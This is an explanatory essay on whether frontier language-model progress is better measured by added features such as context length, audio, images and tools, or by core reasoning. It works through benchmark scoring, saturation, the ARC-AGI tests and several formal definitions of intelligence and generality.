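# Whether added features or better reasoning is the measure of progress in frontier language models

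## Added features, reasoning and how each is tested

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time, and a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, release new ones several times a year. The companies describe each release by two kinds of gain. Some are added features, such as accepting longer documents, images or sound, or searching the web. Others are higher scores on tests of reasoning, such as competition mathematics. Announcements often include both, and people who follow the field disagree about which amounts to progress. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how a model arrives at an answer and how a test scores it.

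### From tokens to answers

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation. Training also relies on predicting the next token. When OpenAI introduced GPT‑4 in March 2023, it said the underlying model had learned to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents, and was then steered towards what users wanted using human feedback.

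The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. The user's question, any attached documents and the earlier conversation all have to fit in it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) put 200,000 tokens at roughly 150,000 words, or more than 500 pages. The number of tokens a text takes up depends on its language and on how the model splits text into tokens. In OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), a new way of splitting text cut a short greeting from 27 tokens to 24 in English, and from 145 to 33 in Gujarati. At that rate, a window of the same size holds over four times as much Gujarati as before. The effective context length, up to which a model still performs a given task to a stated accuracy, can be far shorter than the stated window.

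To process images and audio, an encoder typically divides a picture into small patches, or a recording into short slices, and turns each into a list of numbers of the kind the model uses for a piece of text. *Our next-generation model*, by Pichai and Hassabis, the heads of Google and Google DeepMind, therefore measures every kind of input in tokens. A window of one million tokens holds an hour of video, eleven hours of audio or more than 700,000 words. Before GPT‑4o, ChatGPT's voice mode instead chained three models together, one to transcribe speech, one to answer in text and one to read the answer aloud. The middle model never received tone of voice or background noise, so better reasoning could not have recovered them. GPT‑4o handled sound, images and text in a single network.

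A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. It helps because the model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and writing out the steps adds computation and records partial results that the model can use. Users could always ask for this ("work step by step"), but OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described a model, o1, that had learned to do it through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Its accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. By contrast, GPT‑4's exam results had not improved with the human-feedback stage of its training.

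The harness is the software around a model in a test or product, which feeds it input, keeps its notes and runs its tools. To search the web, for example, a model writes a request in an agreed format, and the harness carries out the search and adds the results to the context window as text. On long jobs the harness also manages the context window. Anthropic found that with Claude Sonnet 4.5, condensing the record of earlier work was not enough, and the harness had to clear the window and restart from a handoff note. An evaluation harness does similar work for a test, and also records and grades the attempts.

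### Where a feature ends and reasoning begins

Feature breadth is the range of inputs, outputs and functions a model offers, including context length, images, audio, memory and tools. Core reasoning is the ability to work out answers to problems whose solutions were not learned beforehand, whatever the format. The two are harder to separate when the definitions are applied to an actual job.

Suppose clause 9 of a 500-page contract lets a tenant sublet after giving thirty days' notice. Clause 71, some four hundred pages later, makes any transfer of occupation a breach unless the landlord has agreed in writing. The larger version of GPT‑4 in 2023 could hold about 50 pages, so it could not have held both clauses and everything between them. A model with a 200,000-token window can, and that is plainly a new feature. But the clauses share hardly any words, so to find the conflict the model also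 has to work out that subletting is a transfer of occupation and that giving notice is not the same as getting consent. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) presents a benchmark for this kind of work, built from contracts that were deliberately altered to include faults. These include sections that set conflicting deadlines and undefined terms that a contract uses interchangeably.

Comparing two clauses in a long contract could depend on a longer context window, better reasoning, or both. Anthropic listed complex contracts among the things its customers were already working on when they asked for a longer window. Microsoft's *OpenAI o1-preview*, a catalogue entry for the early version of o1, recommended that model for comparing contracts because of its reasoning, and described it as particularly effective for workflows with shorter contexts. A tester could try to separate the two abilities by giving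 a model both clauses alone on one page, and then the whole contract. Failure on the single page would suggest weak reasoning, while failure only on the whole contract would suggest trouble using the window. The test would not fully separate them, because picking out the two relevant clauses from several hundred is arguably reasoning too.

### How a benchmark gives a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For a mathematics problem, the rule may be whether the answer matches an answer key, and for a programming task, whether the code passes a set of checks. Tasks carried out by agents (models that act through tools over many steps) need more careful scoring. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, and the outcome to check is whether a reservation exists in the database.

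The most common measure is pass@1, the share of tasks a model gets right on the first attempt. Because systems usually pick tokens partly at random, testers often run each question several times and average the results. If a model is right in *c* of *n* runs on a question, its score there is *c*/*n*, and pass@1 is the mean over all questions. Pass@*k* counts a question as solved if any of *k* attempts is right, so the same model can score higher just by making more attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem 30 percent of the time would solve it at least once in five independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent.

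Results for o1 show how much the scoring rule can matter. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74 percent with one attempt per problem (pass@1), 83 percent when testers took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 percent when a scoring program ranked 1,000 answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of specialist science questions, single attempts and the most common answer gave almost the same result, 77.3 and 78.0 percent. Comparing one company's best-of-many score with another's pass@1 may therefore create a large gap or almost none, depending on the test.

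Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. By September 2024, OpenAI considered two standard mathematics sets, MATH and GSM8K, saturated. GPQA Diamond has since become saturated too. In the table OpenAI published in July 2026, nine models from three companies all score between 92 and 94.6 percent on it.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that a minority of the exam problems used to test GPT‑4 had appeared in its training data. One defence is a held-out test, whose questions the organisers keep from the public and from model developers. Another is to write or collect new questions, as a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did for the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025). New questions are expensive, so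 such tests tend to be small, with wide margins of error. The 2024 AIME, which the field used for a long time, has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points. Even a test whose questions stay secret can lack construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

### How developers have presented their releases

GPT‑4, released in March 2023, brought both better reasoning and added features. OpenAI emphasized its exam results, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT‑4 scored around the top tenth of test takers and its predecessor around the bottom tenth. It also previewed image input, which the public could not yet use. For the next year and a half, announcements often led with features. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) announced an increase in the context window from 9,000 tokens to 100,000.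 To demonstrate it, the company gave the model the full text of *The Great Gatsby* with one line changed and asked it to find the change.

Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, was close to a pure feature release. Anthropic explained in its *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* that it had built new functions on top of Claude 2 rather than making a new base model. Claude 2 had already been trained for a context window of 200,000 tokens, but Anthropic had offered customers only half of that. The update did improve the model's use of the full window, and it roughly halved the rate of false statements. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro followed in February 2024 with a window of up to a million tokens and general performance that Google described as broadly similar to that of its largest existing model. GPT‑4o brought audio and vision in May, while OpenAI put its text, reasoning and coding at the level of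 its predecessor, GPT‑4 Turbo. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 that the longest context windows had grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023.

The emphasis shifted to reasoning on 12 September 2024 with o1‑preview. OpenAI (2024) promoted the model for its reasoning but acknowledged that it could not yet browse the web or accept files and images, and that GPT‑4o would be more capable for many common purposes in the near term. Epoch AI lists the same context window size for both models. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called o1‑preview a trade-off rather than a simple upgrade. Human raters preferred it to GPT‑4o by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks. The FlagEval team says the field's gradual shift towards using more computation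 for reasoning began with this release.

In 2026 companies tend to advertise all kinds of abilities together, and much of the space in their announcements goes to tasks done by agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026), a short note from October, recommends the model in a single sentence for visual reasoning, computer use and writing.

### One announcement, sorted

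OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published on 9 July, is long enough for its claims to be sorted one by one. OpenAI has since released newer models, but the document's form is typical. The figures below compare Sol, the largest of the three GPT‑5.6 models, with its predecessor, GPT‑5.5.

| Claim | GPT‑5.5 | GPT‑5.6 Sol | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs small programs that coordinate its tools | – | new | Feature breadth |
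| Setting that runs four agents in parallel | – | new | Feature breadth (harness) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4: very hard mathematics | 72.5% | 83% | Core reasoning |
| ARC‑AGI‑3: unfamiliar interactive puzzles | 0.43% | 7.78% | Core reasoning |
| MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens: finding the right one of eight similar passages | 74% | 73.8% | Feature breadth (use of the window) |
| GraphWalks, 1 million tokens: tracing links through a large network | 45.4% | 77.1% | Both |
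| MMMU Pro, no tools: college-level questions with images | 81.2% | 83% | Both |
| OSWorld 2.0: operating a desktop computer | 47.5% | 62.6% | Both |
| Agents' Last Exam: long professional tasks in 55 fields | 46.9% | 52.7% | Both |

Few of the test scores measure only added features or only reasoning. The two long-input tests are the most instructive, because OpenAI lists them under the same heading but their results differ. Scores for finding a passage in up to a million tokens did not improve, while scores for following a trail of connections through a million tokens rose by more than 30 points, which is hard to attribute to a longer context window. OpenAI's announcement does not give the size of the window, though three years earlier that number could be the only news in an announcement.

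The parallel-agent setting also makes it harder to tell how much of a score is due to the model. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, OpenAI's text gives Sol's score as 92.2 percent. Its table lists that score for four agents and 90.4 percent for Sol working alone. The underlying model is the same in both cases, so the extra 1.8 points come from the way the harness uses it.

A good part of the announcement is about lower cost, which may well increase a model's use but is neither an added feature nor better reasoning. OpenAI opens with more performance per dollar, and outside testers also looked at cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the two smaller GPT‑5.6 models cost about 50 and 80 percent less per task than Sol.

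### Three views of progress

There are three views on how these gains should count as progress in frontier language models. On the reasoning view, progress means better reasoning on new problems, and added features count only to the extent that they improve it. On the breadth view, progress means a wider range of abilities, including reasoning. On the use view, progress means that models do more work and pose more risk in the world, whatever combination of features and reasoning is responsible.

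## Judging progress by reasoning on new problems

The best-known case for the reasoning view is François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet (2019) pointed out that a developer can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task, either with training data or by building knowledge of the task into the program. For example, OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably, because its skill did not extend to unfamiliar styles of play.

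### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, an overview by the foundation that now runs Chollet's tests, reduces this to the question of how quickly someone can learn. In simplified form, the definition gives a system the following value for each task, and then averages over a chosen range of tasks:

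(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system ends up performing. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples do not reveal. Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the useful information it gained in training.

Suppose two systems both solve 80 percent of a new family of puzzles, the first after training on a million examples and the second after three. An ordinary benchmark would rank them equal. Suppose also that each started with a tenth of the information needed for a solution, that the million examples supplied nine-tenths of it, and that the three examples supplied two-tenths. The results are then:

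- First system: (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.08
- Second system: (0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 2.13

The second system comes out about 27 times as intelligent on this task. This is far smaller than the gap in the number of examples because Chollet counts information, and a near-copy of an earlier example adds hardly any.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because the full formula depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that length. In practice, a tester can only try to hold priors and experience roughly equal for everyone who takes the test.

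### The argument in premises

Chollet was writing about intelligence and not about product announcements, but his definition supports an argument about progress:

1. Added features extend the range of jobs to which people can apply a model.
2. On a job that nobody prepared the model for, only core reasoning can produce the answer.
3. Progress is general only if it carries over to jobs of that kind.
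4. Therefore only better core reasoning shows general progress.

Added features mostly work as the argument assumes. A longer context window lets a model take in a 500-page contract, but does not by itself help it work out that subletting is a transfer of occupation. But some features change what a model can work out. A model that can run code can test a guess and discard it if it fails, and one that keeps notes can build on its earlier results. This is consistent with the view that better reasoning is the measure of progress, but people who hold that view have to measure each feature's effect, because they can't tell from its name whether it improves reasoning.

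Features and broad knowledge, as well as reasoning, can carry over to new problems. A model with image input can receive a photograph of a machine invented after its training ended, and broad knowledge helps because few jobs are new in every respect. But neither features nor knowledge can supply an answer when no learned answer fits, so the claim that only reasoning carries over is sound if limited to those cases.

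The evidence that models' reasoning carries over to new problems is mixed. When it launched its second test in March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) noted that the reasoning systems of the time still needed a lot of human supervision in training to adapt to new domains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the company's puzzlement that GPT‑5.6 Sol had settled a long-standing open problem in mathematics but did badly on simple, unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI traced much of the shortfall to the test's harness, but success on one kind of new problem still had not guaranteed success on another.

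*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), which adopts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition, gives some support to the step from new jobs to general progress. On this account, a system that acquires skills more efficiently can acquire a wider range of them, so greater intelligence implies greater generality. But this concerns what a system could learn, and a model that has gained ten new skills has also become more general in the ordinary sense, even if it learned them inefficiently. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. The conclusion about progress should probably be weakened in the same way. Better reasoning on new problems is good evidence of general progress,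 but the argument does not establish that it is the only kind.

### How the ARC‑AGI puzzles work

Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test that ARC Prize now calls ARC‑AGI‑1. It consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows usually about three input grids, each paired with its output grid. The solver must infer the rule and produce the output for a new input, with every square correct.

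In one of Chollet's sample puzzles, the rule is to pick out the object that appears most often. A simplified version might go as follows:

1. The first input has three blue crosses, two red squares and a green line, with a cross in the top left corner. The output is a single blue cross. The rule could be to copy the blue object, the cross, the object in the corner or the most common object.
2. The second input has four red squares and two blue crosses, with a red square in the corner. The output is one red square, which rules out "blue" and "cross".
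3. In the third input, a green line is in the corner, but yellow rings are the most common object. The output is a yellow ring, which rules out the corner.
4. The test input has five orange arrows and three grey hooks. The answer is one orange arrow, although no arrow appeared in the examples.

Even these puzzles require some prior knowledge, because a solver has to count and to treat touching squares of one colour as an object. Chollet tried to limit the required knowledge to what psychologists think people have from early childhood: that objects hold together and persist, that agents pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. The puzzles require no language and no facts about the world. Chollet intended people and programs to start with similar prior knowledge and get the same few examples, so that a difference in score would reflect a difference in learning.

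ARC‑AGI‑2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. According to ARC Prize, the designers removed puzzles that a program could solve by brute force, trying many candidate rules until one fits. They added puzzles that combine several rules, give symbols a meaning or make the rule depend on context. In a harder version of the counting puzzle, for instance, a red border might mean the solver should choose the rarest object instead of the most common one.

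The designers also tested ARC‑AGI‑2 on people. Epoch AI reports that more than 400 took part, that each evaluation puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts, and that the average score was 60 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) adds that the puzzles required no prior training. The human baseline is therefore 100 percent for a panel of people and 60 percent for the average participant.

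ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also plots score against cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* reports early results in which the human panel cost $17 a task, while OpenAI's o1‑pro cost about $200 a task and solved 1 percent.

Cost per task measures the computation a system uses while answering, whereas the efficiency in Chollet's formula takes into account what the system knew beforehand and what it learned in training. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, and the cost per task would not include that experience.

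### How the scores rose

The table below lists the best-known results. Competition entries ran on limited hardware and were tested on a hidden set of puzzles, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of the companies' models.

| Date | System | ARC‑AGI‑1 | ARC‑AGI‑2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Best result before the year's competition | 33% | – |
| Late 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% | – |
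| Late 2024 | o3‑preview, about $200 a task | 76% | – |
| Late 2024 | o3‑preview, about $20,000 a task | 88% | – |
| March 2025 | o1‑pro | – | 1% |
| November 2025 | Best competition entry | – | 24% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT‑6 | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT‑6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Best competition entry | – | 91.25% |

Through most of 2024, the results fitted Chollet's argument well. ARC Prize (2024) ran a second leaderboard on which entrants could use frontier language models and a thousand times the competition's computing budget, yet scores on the two leaderboards stayed close, so size and knowledge were adding very little. That changed with o3‑preview, an OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes it as the first system to pass the nominal human baseline on ARC‑AGI‑1, although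 the versions of o3 that OpenAI later released scored lower.

These systems also did poorly on ARC‑AGI‑2 at first. Language models without extended reasoning scored zero, and reasoning models stayed in single digits. In mid-2025 ARC Prize concluded that all the leading reasoning systems shared the same limitations and that the field still needed new ideas. By the end of the year ARC Prize (2025) was highlighting one, the refinement loop, in which a system writes a candidate solution, often as a short program, checks it against the example grids and uses the errors to revise it. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent at 20 cents a task.

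The frontier models passed 90 percent in 2026. ARC‑AGI‑1 and ARC‑AGI‑2 are both saturated. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November 2026, lists ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that all scored 98.5 percent on ARC‑AGI‑1. The same entries scored between 89.2 and 95.8 percent on ARC‑AGI‑2, where GPT‑6.2 leads GPT‑6 by one puzzle out of 120.

The competition results of 4 December 2026 were in some ways more impressive because of the restrictions on entrants. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85 percent on the private puzzles within fixed computing limits. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed the target and that Yi‑Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 percent. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) notes that the system ran offline. It could not use a company's largest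 model, and the puzzles were hidden, so it is hard to attribute the score to memorized answers.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), a competitor's account, describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. It started with a freely available language model, compressed to run on four graphics processors for twelve hours. Several agents independently wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent inspected and revised their answers. Frieder credits the result to many choices about design, inference and training rather than to any single component. An ARC‑AGI‑2 score therefore measures the whole system, not just the language model it uses.

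### Objections

One objection is that ARC scores are a poor guide to how useful a system is or how much people like it. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a puzzle-solving program with no neural network that scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC‑AGI‑2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 a task. GPT‑4.5 and Claude 3.7 both scored zero when the test came out, though not on an identical set of puzzles. The program cannot hold a conversation, so nobody choosing an assistant for office work would have preferred it to either model. People's preferences can also diverge from reasoning ability among language models, as they did with o1‑preview.

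Supporters of the reasoning view can reply that usefulness is a matter of skill and Chollet designed ARC to measure something else. That is a fair defence of the definition. But if reasoning matters because it carries over to new jobs, ARC scores should predict success on some of those jobs. Chollet conceded in 2019 that the test's validity was not established. He called his expectations for it "highly speculative" and compared them to the 1970s hope that progress in computer chess would lead to broad cognitive abilities. The objection therefore weakens ARC as evidence more than it weakens the idea that progress means better reasoning.

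Critics also point out that each version of the test has stopped being a challenge for models. The Decoder, a news site, wrote in November 2025 that newer methods were overpowering ARC, as had happened with many earlier benchmarks. Because ARC Prize has responded each time with a harder test, a sceptic could say that "reasoning" has come to mean whatever models cannot do yet. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC‑AGI‑4, which will test the ability to invent new ideas, in early 2027.

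A test that registers real advances in reasoning is useful even if it lasts only two years. In a later article, The Decoder itself judged that saturating the first two ARC‑AGI tests had taken real breakthroughs in AI capabilities, and the score history supports this. More data and larger models had not been enough. Scores jumped when systems began to reason at length and to check and revise their own attempts. This argument is weaker for ARC‑AGI‑1, since some of its puzzles turned out to be solvable by brute force, so some of the points on that test reflected fast searching rather than efficient learning.

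A more technical objection is that the puzzles depend on visual parsing, which is arguably a feature. People see coloured shapes, but a language model typically receives each grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour, and has to work out from the text which squares touch. A cross that a person sees at a glance becomes a handful of digits spread over three rows. A model that misreads the shape gets the same score as one that fails to find the rule.

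Chollet's design assumes that every test-taker can already recognize objects. That is reasonable for people but not for every program, and some developers build this ability in. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network that is given each square's position in the grid, and Case and Danger's program has built-in pattern-matchers for similar basic knowledge. Language models' scores may therefore have risen partly because the models read grids better. That does not undermine the current results, because a model has to both read the grid and find the rule to get a puzzle right.

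### What saturation means for the reasoning view

Frontier models now score far above the average human participant on ARC, the test most closely associated with the reasoning view. Chollet suggested that a program able to solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from demonstrations alone. Anyone who accepted that in 2019 should now either grant that models have made a great deal of general progress or explain why the test was a worse guide than expected.

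Under the formula, one possible explanation is that the scores leave out experience. A frontier model has trained on an enormous quantity of text and other data before it attempts the puzzles, and ARC Prize's table does not show how much of that data resembled the test. Vakde argues that ARC is still unsaturated for data efficiency, excluding large language models and systems trained on masses of artificial puzzles. Vakde's own network, trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half on one graphics card, solved 44 percent of ARC‑AGI‑1 and 7 percent of ARC‑AGI‑2. Faisal mentions another small model trained from scratch that reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC‑AGI‑2. These scores are much lower than GPT‑6.2's, but they come closer to measuring what Chollet defined.

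If the amount of training data decides how intelligent a system is, as this defence holds, then on the reasoning view frontier models' scores were never a clean measure of progress, even in the years when the view's supporters cited low scores as evidence of little progress. The alternative is to keep looking for problems that no one could have trained for. ARC‑AGI‑3, which replaces the static puzzles with unfamiliar games, is an attempt to do that, but GPT‑6.2 scores either 100 percent or 70.3 percent on it, depending on the harness.

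## Judging progress by the range of abilities

A model that cannot process sound cannot transcribe a meeting, however well it reasons. On the breadth view, reasoning is one ability among many, and learning to process sound is progress in its own right, as is learning a new language or improving at mathematics. People who use models for varied work have good reason to hold this view, since most jobs depend on several abilities at once. Its supporters can judge progress without a theory of what produces good performance, but they need a way to add up very different abilities, and they disagree mainly about how to do that.

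### Performance across every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the idea its most general form. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and a reward. Chess is an environment, and so is a game of guessing coin tosses. The intelligence of an agent π is then:

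Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and weighting them all equally would not give a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments because they wanted agents that follow Occam's razor to do well on average. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

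Suppose there were only three environments: coin guessing with a program of 3 bits, a small maze of 5 bits and chess of 10 bits (real programs would be far longer). A chess computer that earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. A crude learner that earns 0.6 at the coins, 0.4 in the maze and nothing at chess scores 0.6/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.0875, about 90 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. Most people would probably agree that the learner is more general, but the size of the gap comes from the weights, and the two agents would tie if the three environments counted equally.

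Critics have focused on this weighting. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that an agent's value depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. If switching languages lengthens an environment's program by only 10 bits, its weight is divided by 1,024. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter concluded for this reason that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

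Nobody can apply the formula to a language model, because no general method can find K. The same problem is an obstacle to calculating Chollet's measure. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which attempts a workable version, describes the original as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Practical versions of the breadth view replace the infinite set of environments with a hand-picked list of tasks.

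### Breadth and depth as separate scales

A model can attempt many tasks and do most of them badly. By 2023 some commentators argued that language models already had artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to match people at most tasks, because they could discuss almost any subject in many languages and handle several kinds of input. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that a model that can write code but is not reliably correct is not yet general enough to count as AGI. They therefore put generality and performance on separate scales.

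"Levels of AGI" classifies AI systems as narrow or general and rates their performance on a scale of Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. Emerging means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and the next three levels correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so one weak result or a few excellent ones don't change its rating. The paper rated the frontier models of September 2023 Emerging overall, because they were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks.

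On this scheme, an added feature counts once the model can use it to do tasks to the required standard. For example, a text-only model might match the median skilled adult on 45 tasks from a list of 100, of which 60 are in text and 40 use images. That is fewer than half, so the model falls short of Competent. If its developer adds image input that is good enough for 10 of the image tasks, the model passes on 55 and moves up a level, with no change in its reasoning. The breadth view is most persuasive in cases like this, because the model can do ten more tasks well. But if the list had contained only the 60 text tasks, the model would have been Competent before it had image input.

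Morris and colleagues acknowledged that unambiguous ratings would require a standardized set of tasks, but they did not supply one. They said the tasks should resemble things people value and should include learning new skills. Being able to do physical tasks adds to a system's generality but is not required. A system also does not have to be in use, since the ratings concern what it could do.

Two grades of generality are also too few to track progress. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, these levels depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. Five levels are better for comparing successive models, since most would count as general on the older scheme, but they still leave open which tasks to count.

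### Generality without a hidden intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, presented the most direct challenge to the reasoning view. They identified three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence:

- **Generality:** developers should aim for systems that do many things.
- **Stability:** a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters.
- **Realism:** a real property called intelligence explains good performance.

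They argued that evaluation needs only the first. In their illustration, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimizes for performance across all three sports and succeeds. Another prepares the robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying athletic intelligence and finds none that fits the sports' conflicting demands.

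The story shows that someone can pursue broad performance without believing in a hidden ability. It is less convincing as evidence that this approach works better, because its outcomes are invented. If the three sports make conflicting demands, the first engineer should have trouble too.

Their empirical evidence is that models' ARC‑AGI scores did not track their standing on LMArena, a leaderboard based on human preferences, or their results on three practical tests, including question answering and extracting information from text. This adds to the evidence that ARC is a poor guide to usefulness, but models may still share a common ability that ARC measures poorly. Dhar and colleagues suggest that scores on different tests might rise together simply because the tasks have overlapping demands, and whether a general factor explains the pattern is a separate statistical question.

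Their positive proposal also has a problem. They first define a model's generality as its expected performance over a population of tasks, which is a mean. A few pages later they argue, correctly, that a mean is inadequate, because two models with the same mean may fail on quite different tasks, one on the trivial ones and the other on the hardest. So their first definition cannot be the whole measure.

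They therefore add a second quantity, the reciprocal of the spread of a model's successes over levels of difficulty, and call it a direct measure of generality. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another does the same up to difficulty 2, the first scores as about 2.8 times as general because its successes have the smaller spread, even though the second can do everything the first can and more. The spread can help describe a model whose performance level is already known, but it cannot measure progress on its own.

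The mean remains the more usable of the two, but it depends on the population of tasks. Suppose one robot scores 0.9 at handball, 0.9 at badminton and 0.1 at polo, and another scores 0.6 at each. With equal weights, the first robot has the higher mean, 0.63 to 0.60. If half the matches are polo, its mean falls to 0.50, below the second robot's 0.60. Dhar and colleagues ask testers to specify a diverse and representative sample of tasks, and show that averaging over *n* independent tasks cuts the error of the estimate by a factor of about √*n*, so sixteen tasks would give a quarter of the error of one. But this assumes testers draw tasks at random from the population they care about. In practice they use existing benchmarks, and having many in coding and mathematics doesn't make up for having none in music.

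### Ten abilities from human testing

One way to choose the tasks less arbitrarily is to borrow them from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as wide-ranging and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on test scores, and that underlies most major intelligence tests. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains, gave each a weight of 10 percent, and scored two OpenAI models, GPT‑4 from 2023 and GPT‑5 from 2025. The table shows the points each model earned, ordered by gain.

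| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT‑4 | GPT‑5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Visual processing | Find the odd one out in a picture | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 | 4 |
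| Working memory | Extend a list of numbers, then reverse it | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Speed | Copy text quickly | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **30** |

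Both new features and better reasoning contributed to the 30-point gain. On-the-spot reasoning, which is close to core reasoning as defined here, supplied 7 points. Mathematics supplied 6 more, though these partly reflect learned methods. Vision and audio supplied 10. The 2 points gained in working memory belong with vision and audio, because GPT‑5 earned them on visual tasks and tasks that combine different kinds of input, while its text score stayed the same. New kinds of input and output therefore account for about 12 points, and reasoning for between 7 and 13.

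Some of the remaining points are mixed as well. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT‑4's weaker reading and writing partly to its small context window, which limited its work on long documents. Of the four points gained in vision, two were for perception and two for generating images and video. GPT‑5 scored zero on visual reasoning, such as working out which flat pattern folds into a cube.

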